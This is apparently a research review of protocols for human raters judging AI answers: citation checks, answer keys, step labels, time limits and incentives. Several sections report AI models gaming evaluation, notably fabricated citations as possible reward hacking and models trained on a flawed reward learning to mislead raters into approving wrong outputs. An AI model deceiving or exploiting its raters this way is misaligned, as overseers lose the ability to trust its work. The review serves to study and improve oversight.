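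Naboulsi concludes that fake citations may be a form of reward hacking, but that the study does not prove it. Post-trained models may instead be following instructions better, so they produce sources when asked, even when they cannot look any up. Showing that the reward causes fake citations would require changing the reward during training, but this study compared models that other people had already trained.

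The study also shows that it is hard to confirm that a source exists. Naboulsi's software looked up each citation in databases such as Crossref and PubMed. On a sample of 50 citations, the lookups agreed with his own blind labels only 46% of the time. An AI judge with web access then re-examined every citation that the databases had not confirmed, which raised agreement to 96%. But 88% of the sample was real, so calling every citation real would have scored 88%. On a harder sample of 150, the full process scored 72%, compared with 55% for calling everything real. Naboulsi also checked 20 of the database confirmations by hand and found that only 12 were correct, and he later had the judge re-examine such cases. He was the only person labelling, so it is not known how often a second person would have disagreed.

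Human raters will face the same ambiguities and need a rule for them. Naboulsi counted a real work with the wrong year or journal as real, because a reader can still find it. He counted a real title attached to another work's authors as invented, because no such work exists. Some of the medical sources were behind paywalls, so raters also need a way to record that they could not open a page, separate from finding that the source does not exist.

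All these percentages measure only whether the cited works exist. Naboulsi had planned a separate category for real works that do not support the claims they are cited for, but the judge never assigned it. An answer therefore counted as clean if all its sources were real, even if none were relevant.

### Three sets of instructions for judging support

WebGPT was a version of GPT-3 that could search the web and follow links through a text interface. It saved useful passages with the page's title and domain name, then wrote its answer from them. Raters compared two answers to the same question, each with its own references. Nakano and colleagues instructed them to look for answers that were relevant, coherent and supported by trustworthy sources. Raters could add more detailed annotations, but Nakano and colleagues trained only on the final verdict of whether one answer was better than, worse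 than or as good as the other overall. They collected about 21,500 comparisons and used around 16,000 of them to train their final reward models.

A preference label does not record the rater's reasons, so an answer with weaker support can still win if the rater finds it more useful. Nakano and colleagues found that their raters had trouble spotting subtle fabrications in the answers, even though the instructions stressed accuracy.

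Menick and colleagues asked raters two questions before the overall comparison. The first was whether the answer was plausible, that is, a reasonable, on-topic response in a conversation. The second was whether the quote supported the answer, which required evidence "sufficient to convince you that the whole answer is true". If a rater needed any further information to be convinced, the answer counted as unsupported. Raters had to prefer an answer that passed both tests over one that did not, and could choose based on helpfulness, brevity or fluency only when the answers had equal results. They also had to explain their choice in at least seven words.

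GopherCite's software did part of the checking by restricting quotes, as the model generated them, to text that appeared word for word in the retrieved page. Raters therefore didn't have to search for the passage or check whether the model had made it up. They were instructed to use nothing outside the rating app, which did not show the page's web address. This setup saves time, but it removes the fifth step and reduces the third to reading only what the model quoted.

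The raters were native English speakers in the UK with at least an undergraduate degree. To select them, Menick and colleagues had 100 people judge 20 comparisons that the researchers had already judged. The 24 who agreed with the researchers at least 85% of the time, on both questions and on the overall preference, joined the pool. Three more rounds expanded the pool to 113 people, who provided all the training labels. This kind of screening removes careless raters, but it also selects people who miss the same errors the researchers miss.

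To test whether raters really judge how well evidence supports an answer, the researchers took correct answers to 115 questions and changed only the attached evidence.

| Evidence shown with a correct answer | Rated both plausible and supported |
|---|---|
| Random sentence from the right Wikipedia article | 3.5% |
| First sentence of the article | 19.1% |
| Sentence sharing the most distinctive words with the question and answer | 51.3% |
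| Paragraph chosen by a human annotator | 83.5% |

Raters rejected correct answers almost every time when the quote was random. Visitors to Search Arena, who were not asked whether citations supported the claims, seem to have given irrelevant citations nearly full credit. The two groups differed in many ways, but asking about support directly plausibly explains much of the gap. The third row is harder to interpret because some of those sentences must have contained the answer, others may have passed because they used the right words, and the percentage does not separate the two.

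The GopherCite reward model received the same evidence as the raters, unlike the reward models in Wen and colleagues' reading task. It also learned to predict whether the raters would mark an answer as both plausible and supported.

The Attributable to Identified Sources guidelines, which Hannah Rashkin and colleagues wrote for evaluating generated text, separate support from truth more strictly than GopherCite's instructions do. The rater first decides whether the statement can be understood in its context, and stops if it can't. The rater then asks whether it would be right to put "according to this source" in front of the statement, without judging whether the source is correct. GopherCite's raters had to mark an answer as unsupported if they knew it was false, so the same answer could pass with one rater and fail with another who knew more.

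### How a supported claim can be false

Menick and colleagues tested GopherCite on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to attract common misconceptions, and found that raters marked far more of its answers as supported than as true. One group of raters judged the answers with their quotes in the usual way and marked 59.3% as plausible and supported. In a separate evaluation, raters saw the same answers without the quotes, alongside a list of trusted correct and incorrect answers, and marked only 22.4% as true.

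At least 36.9% of all the answers, or 62% of the supported ones, were supported but false. This minimum assumes that every true answer was supported. TruthfulQA is meant to be difficult, so the share would probably be much lower for ordinary questions. Quoting sources did little to help here, since 22.2% of the answers were both true and informative, compared with 21.2% when the underlying model answered without quotes.

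Some of these errors come from reading the quote too loosely. Asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page that mentioned the company's slogan. Asked what firemen do to houses containing controversial books, it answered "burn them" and quoted a description of the novel *Fahrenheit 451*. Writing out the full claim, as in the first step, shows that the first page supports only a claim about a slogan and the second only a claim about firemen in a novel. Neither supports the answer as a claim about the real world. Raters' comments suggest that they knew these answers were untrue and marked them as supported anyway. A separate box for "supported, but I believe it is false" would have let them record both judgements.

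Other false claims pass even a strict check against their sources because the sources themselves are wrong. WebGPT told one questioner that the power of thought can make a wish come true, a claim it took from an unreliable website. Only the fifth step catches such errors. WebGPT's raters did have instructions about trustworthy sources, and 54% of its answers to TruthfulQA were both true and informative, more than twice GopherCite's share. Nakano and colleagues credit those instructions and the Bing search engine's filtering for making WebGPT less likely than GPT-3 to repeat misconceptions. The comparison with GopherCite is only suggestive because the two systems also used different models and search methods.

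Requiring a quote can penalize a true answer. If no page on the web explains that Red Bull does not make people grow wings, a truthful answer has nothing to cite, while the false answer can quote the slogan. Menick and colleagues point out that the correct answer to a question about how much of the brain people use was easier to support, because articles debunk the myth that it is only 10%. Negative and statistical claims are also hard to support with a quote. To support the claim that no US president was ever an AI researcher, a system would need to list every president's occupation, which does not fit in a short quote. A protocol should therefore let raters accept a common-sense argument, or a calculation they can repeat, when no single passage could prove the claim.

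Selective quotation is harder to detect, because every source the rater opens may be real, relevant and accurately quoted. A system can cite the one study that found an effect and omit several that failed to reproduce it. Nakano and colleagues warn that their procedure encourages this, because it rewards whatever references raters find convincing. To judge whether a source is representative, raters have to look at sources the system did not cite. They can find these with a search engine, which takes more time, or get help from someone arguing the other side.

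### Checking only some of the claims

Checking every claim is slow. Answers in Search Arena cited 5.7 sources on average for simple factual questions and 6.9 for recommendations. If an answer makes six cited claims and each takes a minute and a half to check, the checks add nine minutes to a rating that would otherwise take 2.4 minutes. The rater then completes about five ratings an hour instead of 25.

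Raters can save work by checking only a sample of claims. LongEval (Krishna et al., 2023), a set of guidelines for judging whether long summaries are faithful to their source, supports doing this when the goal is to compare models. In its tests, scores based on some of a summary's statements closely tracked scores based on all of them. Chance errors in individual summaries tend to cancel out over a large set, so raters can find out which of two models makes more unsupported claims with much less checking.

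A training label is a verdict on one answer, and there the errors do not cancel. If an answer makes n claims, of which m are bad, and the rater checks k of them at random, the probability of missing every bad one is

C(n − m, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With six claims, one of them bad, a rater who checks three misses the bad one half the time. If two are bad, the rater misses both only 20% of the time.

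This lets us compare the effort required for full and partial checks. As in the earlier example, half the answers are wrong, and raters who check nothing approve 40% of the wrong ones. Assume also that a check that covers a bad claim always finds it. Raters still approve 40% of the wrong answers that a partial check misses.

| Bad claims in each wrong answer | Claims checked | False approval rate | Extra rater time per false approval avoided |
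|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 6 | all 6 | 0% | 45 minutes |
| 1 of 6 | 3 at random | 20% | 45 minutes |
| 2 of 6 | all 6 | 0% | 45 minutes |
| 2 of 6 | 3 at random | 8% | 28 minutes |

When a wrong answer contains a single bad claim, checking half the claims takes half the time and prevents half the false approvals, so partial checking is no more efficient than full checking. Partial checking is more efficient when bad claims occur together, as they might when a model supports a wrong conclusion with several weak claims. The table leaves out the time that raters doing full checks can save on wrong answers by stopping at the first claim that fails.

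Raters can do better than a random sample if they know which claims the conclusion depends on. In a medical answer, they should check the claim that a drug is safe for children before checking the year regulators approved it. But predictable checks are risky once the labels are used for training, because training can produce answers that pass whatever raters usually check, as happened with the programs in Wen and colleagues' experiment. If raters always check the first two citations, a system could learn to put its bad claims third. A reasonable compromise is to require raters to check every claim that would change the verdict if it were false, and to have the software pick one or two of the others at random after the system has finished its answer.

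## Giving raters the correct answer

Looking up sources is slow, and it can't settle a claim if the sources are wrong. If the correct answer is already known, the developer can show it to the rater. A rater who has it has little reason to approve a wrong answer, even if the argument for that answer is fluent. Whether the rater also notices a bad argument for a correct answer depends on what the developer provides.

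### Four things a rater can be given

A short probability question serves as an example. Someone tosses two fair coins, looks at both, and says yes when asked whether at least one landed heads. How likely is it that both did? The answer is 1/3, because three equally likely results remain (heads-heads, heads-tails and tails-heads) and one of them has two heads.

Suppose an AI system also answers 1/3, and justifies it by saying that there can be zero, one or two heads, that these three cases are equally likely, and that the chance of two heads is therefore 1/3. The second step is false, because one head comes up half the time and each of the other cases a quarter of the time. The argument also ignores the reply. Without the reply, the same reasoning would still give 1/3, but the right answer would be 1/4.

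A rater with the answer key sees 1/3 in both the key and the AI's answer, and approves. Other kinds of help would reveal more, but each can leave something hidden.

| Given to the rater | What it reveals | What it can leave hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer | Whether the conclusion is right | Whether any step is valid |
| Full reference solution | One valid route, for comparison | Whether a different route is also valid |
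| Test results | Whether a method or program works on the cases tried | Failures on other cases |
| Later or simulated consequences | Whether acting on the answer turned out well | Luck, and effects outside the period or people observed |

The reference solution would help a careful rater here. But like the flawed justification, it mentions three equally likely cases, one of which has two heads, so a hurried rater could think the two agree. Applying the flawed reasoning to the question without the reply reveals the fault at once. Acting on the answer would not reveal it, since anyone who bet on the original question at odds based on 1/3 would break even in the long run.

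### What raters of mathematical steps saw

Two older experiments collected human judgments on each step of a mathematical solution, but they gave raters different help. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022) used grade-school word problems. Each rater saw the problem, a full reference solution and the model's solution, and marked the first step with a major mistake, meaning a step that was incorrect or that had to be undone before anyone could reach the right solution. Steps before it counted as correct, and that step and all later ones as incorrect. Of 91 candidates, 21 passed a qualifying test. The researchers later dropped the labels of four who often disagreed with others, leaving 1,560 labelled solutions.

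They used these labels to train a process reward model, which predicts whether the steps so far are correct. They compared it with an outcome reward model, trained only on whether the final answer matched the key. They used each reward model to help choose among 96 solutions per problem. Human raters then checked solutions with the right final answer to count how many contained a wrong step.

| How the model was trained, and how its solution was chosen | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
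|---|---|---|
| Rewarded for right final answers; majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Trained to imitate human solutions; majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Trained to imitate human solutions; outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Trained to imitate human solutions; process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |

The models in the first two rows give almost the same number of wrong answers, so someone who had only the answer key could barely tell them apart. But about a fifth of the first model's right answers relied on a wrong step. When the model was asked how many face masks a man uses in two days, it stated that "there are 2 days in a day" and then correctly answered 12.

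Human step labels contributed less to the result in the last row than it might seem. The outcome reward model did nearly as well without any, and the gap between 4.4% and 3.5% is well within the noise. Its predictions agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, but with answer labels, the kind it was trained on, only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a sound step was easier than working out the answer. In arithmetic, a wrong step usually spoils the result, so answer labels also reveal a lot about the steps. The researchers expect this to hold less well in other domains. For instance, manipulating users may earn an assistant higher satisfaction ratings.

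Even with a reference solution, raters found it hard to judge the steps behind a right answer. On training problems, most of which the model tended to get wrong, they agreed closely about where the first mistake was (a kappa of 0.915). When they judged whether a solution with a right answer was entirely sound, kappa fell to 0.34. This is partly because kappa drops when nearly every item gets the same verdict. But the raters also rarely objected to the same solutions. Of the 200 solutions behind the table's last row, at least one of two raters objected to 13, and both objected to only one. Uesato and colleagues suggest that a wrong answer usually comes from a clear-cut mistake, whereas a fault in a solution with a right answer can be subtle. Raters who see a wrong final answer also know that there is a mistake to look for.

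In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI had raters mark the steps of solutions to the harder problems in the MATH dataset. Raters saw the correct final answer but no reference solution. The researchers thought a reference solution might bias raters towards one route, while the answer alone could help them resolve their own misunderstandings. Raters marked each step as positive, negative or neutral and stopped at the first negative one. To join, they had to agree with the researchers on at least 75% of 30 screening questions.

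The resulting dataset has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. The researchers mostly chose solutions that their current reward model scored highly despite a wrong final answer, because these would teach the model the most. Only about 14% of the labelled solutions ended in the right answer. Raters with the key could therefore usually tell that a solution contained an error, but they had much less practice at spotting faulty reasoning that led to a right answer.

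For each of 500 held-out problems, the process reward model picked one of 1,860 solutions generated by a version of GPT-4, and 78.2% of its picks had the right final answer. On recent school and competition exams in mathematics and science, where it picked from 100 solutions per problem, it was right 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for an outcome reward model and 61.3% for majority voting. Because the two reward models were trained on different solutions, Lightman and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison with smaller models. They used their large process reward model in place of human raters to label the same solutions in two ways, either step by step or with a single verdict that required every step to be correct. A third set of labels came from checking final answers against the answer key.

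Labeling each step produced the best reward model. Giving each solution a single label based on its steps also worked noticeably better than labeling it by whether its final answer matched the key. Both of these methods give one label per solution, so the difference comes from what was checked. Lightman and colleagues attribute it to solutions that reach the right answer by incorrect reasoning. This comparison is the closest either experiment comes to measuring the harm done by a rater who checks only the answer key. But the rater was a model, and the researchers never trained the solution-writing model against any of these rewards. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that a learned judge of steps can be gamed in the same way as a learned judge of whole answers.

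### Deciding what counts as a wrong step

Lightman and colleagues saw no simple way to automate step labels. Researchers have since automated this labelling for problems that software can translate into formal logic. *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (2025) describes labelling logical steps with Z3, a program that checks whether a conclusion follows from its premises. This removes the human rater, but the translation can go wrong. *LeanPRM* (2026) gives the example of a step that correctly used a theorem about divisibility. The proof checker Lean rejected it because the translated line named the theorem in a form that the installed library did not accept, and the step was labelled in the data as misapplying the theorem.

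A protocol also has to specify whether a true but unexplained step counts as wrong. The *LeanPRM* labels mark the first step that isn't justified, whereas ProcessBench, a public test set, counts a missing justification as an error only if it affects the solution's validity. *LeanPRM* attributes most of its verifier's poor performance on ProcessBench to this difference, but hasn't tested this explanation.

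Vaguer criteria give worse labels. *PRO-Step* (2026) reports an audit of step labels for question-answering systems that search for information. A second AI model agreed closely with the original labels on steps that gave an answer (a kappa of 0.82) but hardly at all on reasoning steps (0.12). Reasoning steps made up only a tenth of the audit, so the second figure is rough. To label them, the labeller had to decide whether the text provided "new useful information", which two careful people could easily judge differently. For justifications, it is safer to ask raters whether a step follows from the earlier steps and the question than whether it is helpful.

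### When the key sets the reward

In an appendix to their experiment on misleading models, Wen and colleagues used the correct answers to train the models, without showing them to the raters. The training algorithm rewarded the reading model only if it chose the correct option, and the programming model only if its program passed every test supplied with the problem. Raters then judged outputs for 160 of the original 250 questions.

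Correctness improved, while approval rose only slightly or fell. The false approval rate rose far less than it had after training against imitations of human judgement. Wen and colleagues conclude that the flawed reward had taught the models to exploit raters' weaknesses.

The two tasks produced this result in different ways. On programming, raters became more confident and better calibrated, meaning that their confidence matched their accuracy more closely. On reading, the arguments were generally unconvincing, so raters often chose "unsure". The model had received the same reward for a correct option whether its argument was sound or nonsense. An "unsure" rating counted as not approving the output, so some of the apparent protection may be hesitation that also kept raters from approving correct answers. Chandna and colleagues later found that the main experiment's code cut the stories short.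 If this run cut them short in the same way, the model would also have had little evidence to argue from.

Rewarding correct answers removes a reason to deceive raters, but it doesn't give the model a reason to justify its answers well. A program has to work to earn the reward, whereas a model answering a multiple-choice question can earn it with a bad argument as long as it chooses the correct answer.

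### High agreement without a control group

Raters with verified answers can agree almost perfectly. *Halluscoring 2026* (Alansari, Bouchekif and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition to detect false claims in Arabic answers. For one of its datasets, two people who had verified answers and supporting evidence labelled 17 AI models' answers to 827 questions as hallucinated (containing invented or unsupported claims presented as fact) or not. Their agreement, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.94 to 0.98 depending on the model.

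Nobody labelled the same items without the verified answers, so it is unclear whether the answers caused the raters' agreement. The questions may have been easy to judge, the instructions may have been unusually clear, or the two raters may have worked well together. A control group would need similar raters, the same outputs and the same instructions, but no verified answers. The test would also have to compare accuracy instead of kappa, using labels made independently of the verified answers.

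The competition made this kind of comparison, but with AI systems instead of people. Each system saw a question and the answer it had to judge, either alone or with six candidate answers, one of them correct but not marked. Seeing the candidates raised the average score by 4.4 points on questions about Islam and by 10.3 points on a wider set of topics. One system did slightly better without them. Half of each score depended on picking the correct candidate as well, so these gains can't be converted into a change in false approvals.

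One of the dataset's questions asks in which year the poet Nizar Qabbani graduated from Cairo University. A model replied "In the year 1945". The reference answer also gives 1945, but for the University of Damascus, and the annotators marked the reply as hallucinated. Raters would have accepted the reply if the key had listed only the year. For questions that may contain a false assumption, the key should therefore be a full sentence.

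In a second dataset in the competition, annotators judged the complete response, not just its conclusion. A response with a wrong supporting date, quotation or citation counted as hallucinated even if its main answer was right. Annotators agreed closely (kappa = 0.92), so the stricter rule need not produce much disagreement on factual questions. However, it gives errors in the answer and errors in the justification the same label.

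### Judging the steps before seeing the key

A rater who knows the correct answer may be more forgiving of a weak step that leads to it. AI models take advantage of answers they can see. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) removed the answer options from a set of mathematics and engineering questions, and one strong model's score fell from 69.3% to 55.6%. In one example, the model had worked backwards from the options, as people also do in exams. This is evidence about solving problems rather than grading them, but a rater with the answer key could also work backwards from it.

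A protocol can limit this by holding the key back:

1. The rater reads the question and the output, and marks the first step that does not follow, or marks every step as sound.
2. The software locks that verdict and reveals the key.
3. The rater compares the final answers and explains any change of mind about the steps, without overwriting the first verdict.

The two verdicts then determine what happens next.

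| Steps, judged first | Final answer matches the key | Final answer does not match |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | Approve the answer and the justification | Look for a missed error, or dispute the key |
| Faulty | Approve the answer only; a second rater without the key checks the fault | Reject both |

Suppose that 50 of 100 outputs reach the right answer, and that 10 of those 50 do so by invalid reasoning, about the rate that Uesato and colleagues found in the model rewarded for final answers. Raters who only compare answers with the key approve all 50, so 20% of the approved justifications are invalid. Now suppose raters judge the steps first, miss 40% of the invalid arguments and wrongly reject 10% of the valid ones. Among the outputs with right answers, they approve 36 valid justifications and 4 invalid ones, so the invalid share falls to 10%. They also approve the steps of 20 outputs with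 wrong answers, but they reject all 20 after checking the answers against the key.

The developer can use those 20 to measure how often raters miss a faulty argument when they don't know the correct answer, which is impossible if they see it first. Raters probably miss faulty arguments more often when the system's answer is right, since Uesato and colleagues' raters found faults more debatable in those cases.

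Neither Uesato and colleagues nor Lightman and colleagues tested this order, because their raters had the answer from the start. The improvement from 20% to 10% is calculated from assumed error rates. A developer could measure the actual improvement by randomly assigning raters to see the key before or after judging the steps, using outputs that all have right answers but differ in whether the reasoning is valid. Judging the steps first will be slower, because a rater who sees the key first can reject a wrong answer without reading the argument.

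### Wrong keys

A rater who trusts a wrong answer key rejects correct answers and approves any output that makes the same mistake as the key. As the AI system improves, wrong keys account for a larger share of its apparent errors. Suppose 5% of keys are wrong, the system is right 80% of the time whether or not the key is correct, and a wrong key never matches the system's answer. The system then disagrees with a correct key on 19% of questions and with a wrong key on 5%, so about 21% of disagreements (5/24) involve a wrong key. If the system were right 95% of the time, that share would be just over half.

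The same arithmetic applies to question sets built to be hard. Humanity's Last Exam includes only expert-written questions that leading AI models failed. This filter removes questions that a model can answer when their answer keys are correct, but keeps nearly all questions with wrong keys. In 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse audited the chemistry and biology questions and reported that published research contradicted a substantial share of the answers. Developers who select training questions because their model keeps failing them apply the same filter, so they should have an expert re-derive the keys before using the questions.

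Even with a correct key, a rater or software can reach the wrong verdict by failing to recognise the same answer in another form. Aggarwal and colleagues compared a rule-based checker with the AI model o3 on answers such as equations and matrices. They collected 168 cases in which the two disagreed about whether an answer matched the key, and human labels agreed with o3 in 94% of them. The sample leaves out cases where both were wrong, so 94% is not o3's overall accuracy. The result does suggest that when simple software reports a mismatch, the answer should be checked again before it is rejected.

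### Questions without a key

When no key exists, an expert can sometimes write one. Suppose this takes 30 minutes, half of the outputs are wrong, and raters without the key would approve 40% of the wrong ones. If the key stops all these false approvals, it prevents an average of 0.2 per rating. If it is used for only one rating, the expert spends 150 minutes per false approval avoided. If it is used for six, roughly the number of solutions per problem in Lightman and colleagues' data, that falls to 25 minutes. Under similar assumptions, checking every citation took 45 minutes of ordinary rater time per false approval avoided. Keys are most efficient when raters judge many outputs to the same question.

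Having a model write the answer key is cheaper but riskier. If a judge writes its own key and gets a question wrong, it will approve answers that repeat its mistake. In *No Free Labels* (2025), Krumdick and colleagues tested AI judges with and without reference answers. The judges agreed less with human experts on questions the judges could not answer themselves, and giving them correct references written by people largely removed this drop in agreement. A weaker judge with good references agreed with experts more than a stronger judge with model-written references did.

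Some developers accept the risk because they see no alternative. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) uses a test of code quality in which senior engineers scored 15 of the 54 sets of files, and a model calibrated on those scores rated the other 39. The paper concedes that it argues against this arrangement, but says the only alternative was no test at all. Because it discloses this, readers know that for most items a high score means agreement with a model.

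Advice may have no single correct answer, only better and worse results. In *RLHS* (Liang et al., 2025), evaluators rated an AI system's advice after seeing a simulated outcome instead of immediately. In one setting, an assistant helped customers choose products, and the outcome could show whether the purchase met their needs. Models trained on these later ratings misled people less than models trained on immediate ones. Much of the training feedback came from language models playing customers, so the results are weaker evidence about human raters than about the method.

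Liang and colleagues argue that showing raters outcomes helps even if the AI system simulates them itself, because raters no longer have to rely on predictions influenced by the system's advice. But if the system wrongly believes that a television has some feature, its simulated customer may find that it does. Catching that mistake requires real outcomes or the manufacturer's specifications. Even then, a good outcome only shows that the advice worked for this customer, and the reason the system gave for it may still have been bad.

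## Giving raters more time and a search engine

For many questions there is no answer key, and the developer cannot wait to see how a piece of advice turns out. Raters then have to check the justification for themselves. A developer can allow them more time, pay them for accurate verdicts or let them use a search engine. Protocols often combine these changes, and if the false approval rate then falls, nobody can tell which change was responsible or which is worth its cost. A fair test of each one varies only that change:

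| Change | What differs between the groups | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Longer limit | Minutes allowed per rating | Hourly pay, bonuses, sources |
| Reason to use the time | Bonus or penalty for accuracy | Minutes allowed, average pay, sources |
| Outside information | Access to a search engine | Minutes allowed, bonuses, any documents supplied |

Hourly pay matters because raters who earn a fixed amount per rating earn less per hour if they use a longer time limit. Searching also takes time, so raters with a search engine should get the same number of minutes as raters without one.

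A developer can also assign raters to all eight combinations at once. Every rating then counts towards all three comparisons, so the 300 ratings of wrong outputs needed for one comparison in the earlier example are enough for all three. Testing whether the effect of one change depends on another takes about four times as many ratings for an effect of the same size. Such dependence is likely, since a longer time limit helps little if the rater has no reason to use it.

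### What a time limit costs

*QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021) introduced the reading test that Wen and colleagues later used, and compared how well people answered its questions with and without a time limit. The readers came from one pool of 45 crowdworkers who had passed a qualifying test. In the timed version, workers could take as long as they liked to read a question and its four possible answers, then had 40 seconds to skim or search the passage and five more to choose. In the untimed version, workers read the whole passage and answered 20 questions about it. Timed workers were right 48.2% of the time and untimed workers 91.2%, compared with 25% for guessing.

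The time limit probably doesn't account for the whole gap. Untimed workers saw all 20 questions about one passage together, while timed workers got a new passage for each question. The bonus for a right answer was $0.50 without the limit and $0.20 with it. The gold labels also came mostly from the untimed workers' answers, although a majority vote among fresh readers matched those labels 93.5% of the time. Timed accuracy rose from 39.5% in the first round to 58.4% in the last, with no extra time. Pang and colleagues think workers found better ways to search the passages, though some weak workers had also left by then. A short trial with new raters could therefore make a tight limit look more harmful than it is.

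Removing the time limit added surprisingly little working time in this study. Timed workers needed about 1.2 minutes per question, including the time to read it, and untimed workers needed about 2.8, including three extra judgements on the quality of each question. Each wrong answer avoided therefore took less than four extra minutes. The added time was this small because untimed workers read each passage once for 20 questions. Reading almost 4,000 words takes about 16 minutes, so answering only one question per passage would have taken nearly 40 extra minutes per wrong answer avoided. A developer with many outputs about the same long document can save time by giving them to the same rater.

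These readers were answering questions, whereas a rater also has to resist an argument for the wrong answer. A longer time limit helps only raters who are running out of time, as the readers in Wen and colleagues' study were.

Extra minutes also become less useful as they accumulate. Lijo uses a formula from search theory. If a person needs κ minutes on average to find an error, the chance of finding it within V minutes is

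1 − exp(−V/κ)

With κ = 5, a rater finds 45% of errors in 3 minutes, 70% in 6 and 95% in 15. Suppose half the outputs are wrong, and raters use all their time and approve every output in which they find no error. Raising the limit from 3 minutes to 6 then adds 24 minutes of rating time for each false approval avoided, while raising it from 6 to 15 adds 72. A developer can estimate κ by letting a pilot group work without a limit and recording when each rater finds the error. The formula assumes that raters would find every error eventually, but some questions are beyond them even with web access, such as the graduate-level science questions in the test GPQA.

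### Time limits in commercial rating work

Casilli (2025), in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)*, reprints part of a Guardian report on the people who rate answers from Google's Gemini models. One rater, who worked for the contractor GlobalLogic, had 30 minutes per task at first. About six months later, she had 15 minutes to read, fact-check and rate responses of roughly 500 words, sometimes more.

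A rough calculation suggests how much that could matter. Reading 500 words takes about two minutes. If checking a claim takes a minute and a half, as in the earlier example, a rater has time to check 18 claims under the old limit and 8 under the new one. If the response makes 20 claims, one of them bad, and the rater picks claims at random, the chance of missing the bad one rises from 10% to 60%.

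Google told the Guardian that these ratings help measure how well its systems work but "do not directly impact our algorithms or models", according to Futurism's *AI Grunt Work*. If so, hurried ratings would distort Google's measurements but not the training reward. That is less serious, although a company that uses such measurements to choose between models could still choose the more persuasive one.

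Other reports describe similar pressure. In 2023 Bloomberg saw documents that gave Google's contractors as little as three minutes to audit an answer, according to OSnews' *Google's AI chatbot is trained by humans who say they're overworked*. Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* covers a December 2024 report that Google had told GlobalLogic not to let raters skip prompts outside their expertise. Raters were to rate the parts they understood and note what they didn't know. They need more time to check an unfamiliar subject properly because they have to learn the basics first.

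The problem extends beyond Google. Infobae's *Las plataformas que entrenan IA contratan a médicos y abogados* (2026) mentions journalist Josh Dzieza's interviews with more than 30 people who do this kind of work through online platforms. Nearly all described growing demands, less time per task and falling pay. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* describes a communications expert whose client sharply cut the time for each task and withheld pay for work that ran over. Under such a rule, a rater who opens one more source near the time limit risks losing pay for the whole task.

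These are workers' accounts, some of them anonymous, and people with complaints may be more willing to talk to reporters. The accounts also include no measurements of accuracy. Research on patent examiners gives a better idea of how time pressure affects verdicts. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, cites a finding that examiners searched less, granted more patents and granted patents of lower average validity after promotions that reduced their hours per application. A promotion can also change an examiner's pay and duties, but this is the pattern we would expect if reviewers who are short of time approve whatever they have not found a reason to reject.

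### Making checks worth the effort

Raters with plenty of time may still not check anything. International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* summarises interviews by the news site 404 Media. One contractor, who had trained models for several companies, admitted to choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst. Contractors who audit others' work on OpenAI projects treat unusually fast work as one sign of AI use. But a rater who chooses at random can avoid looking fast by leaving the page open longer.

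Paying for accuracy gives raters a reason to check, but the payment may have to be large. Suppose a rater values their time at $18 an hour, and a check takes five minutes and always reveals an error if there is one. The check then costs the rater $1.50. If the rater would otherwise approve the output, checking it improves the verdict only when the output is wrong. It is worth the rater's time if

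(chance that the output is wrong) × (bonus for a correct verdict) > $1.50

When half the outputs are wrong, the bonus has to exceed $3. When one in ten is wrong, it has to exceed $15.

A developer can pay this bonus only where it already knows the right verdict, usually on hidden test items. These are outputs with gold labels, mixed in with the rest so that raters can't identify them. If a tenth of the items are test items, each bonus has to be ten times as large to have the same effect, which means more than $30 or $150 in the two cases. Few developers are likely to pay that much. The threat of losing future work costs less, and Pang and colleagues removed workers whose accuracy fell too low.

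Test items also have to be hard enough. In their timed version, Pang and colleagues wrote one question in each set of ten to be answerable in 45 seconds, for example by searching the passage for a quotation. Workers got 83.8% of these right, but less than half of the ordinary questions. The easy questions served their purpose of showing that people were trying, but were a poor measure of how often those people were right. A rating project needs some test items whose error raters can find only by opening the source.

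Some projects have no gold labels, so they pay for agreement instead. In the untimed version, workers earned the bonus when their answer matched the most common answer among other workers and the question's writer. This works well if most people are right, as they were here. But if most raters approve a persuasive wrong answer, a rater who checked it and rejected it loses the bonus.

The calculation above also explains why raters might check less when they expect few errors. If a rater believes that errors are ten times rarer than they are, a check seems worth a tenth of its real value. Naito cites evidence that human reviewers check less when errors are rare. This effect is separate from the tendency to miss rare targets, which Caruso and colleagues studied.

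The AI reviewer in Lijo's experiment made the same calculation. It usually checked nothing when told that only 3% of the briefs contained an error. It could look up nine figures per brief, and its instructions counted each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as 600. A full check therefore took 27 minutes, while skipping it meant an expected loss of 18 minutes at the stated rate and 180 at the true rate of 30%. In another version, Lijo gave the same false rate but told the model to treat claims about past accuracy as unverified. In 26 of 40 reviews, the model called the 3% rate unverified and then checked nothing.

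A developer can get human raters to expect errors by including more wrong answers among the test items, but in Epping and colleagues' experiment this also led to more false alarms.

### When searching makes people believe false claims

Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023), in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, found that searching online can make people less likely to reject false claims in news articles. They ran five experiments in the United States between late 2019 and late 2021. Participants read popular articles and judged whether the central claim was true or false/misleading, or said they could not determine it. Professional fact-checkers judged the same articles, and their most common verdict was the gold label.

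| Experiment | Comparison | False articles rated true | True articles rated true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. New articles | Random groups, one encouraged to search | +5.7 points | +7.2 points |
| 2. New articles | Same people before and after searching | +7.1 | +2.1 (not significant) |
| 3. Same articles, months later | Same people before and after searching | +6.6 | +4.7 |
| 4. New articles about COVID-19 | Same people before and after searching | +6.7 | +3.0 (not significant) |
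| 5. New articles | Random groups, one required to search Google | +10.7 | +15.0 |

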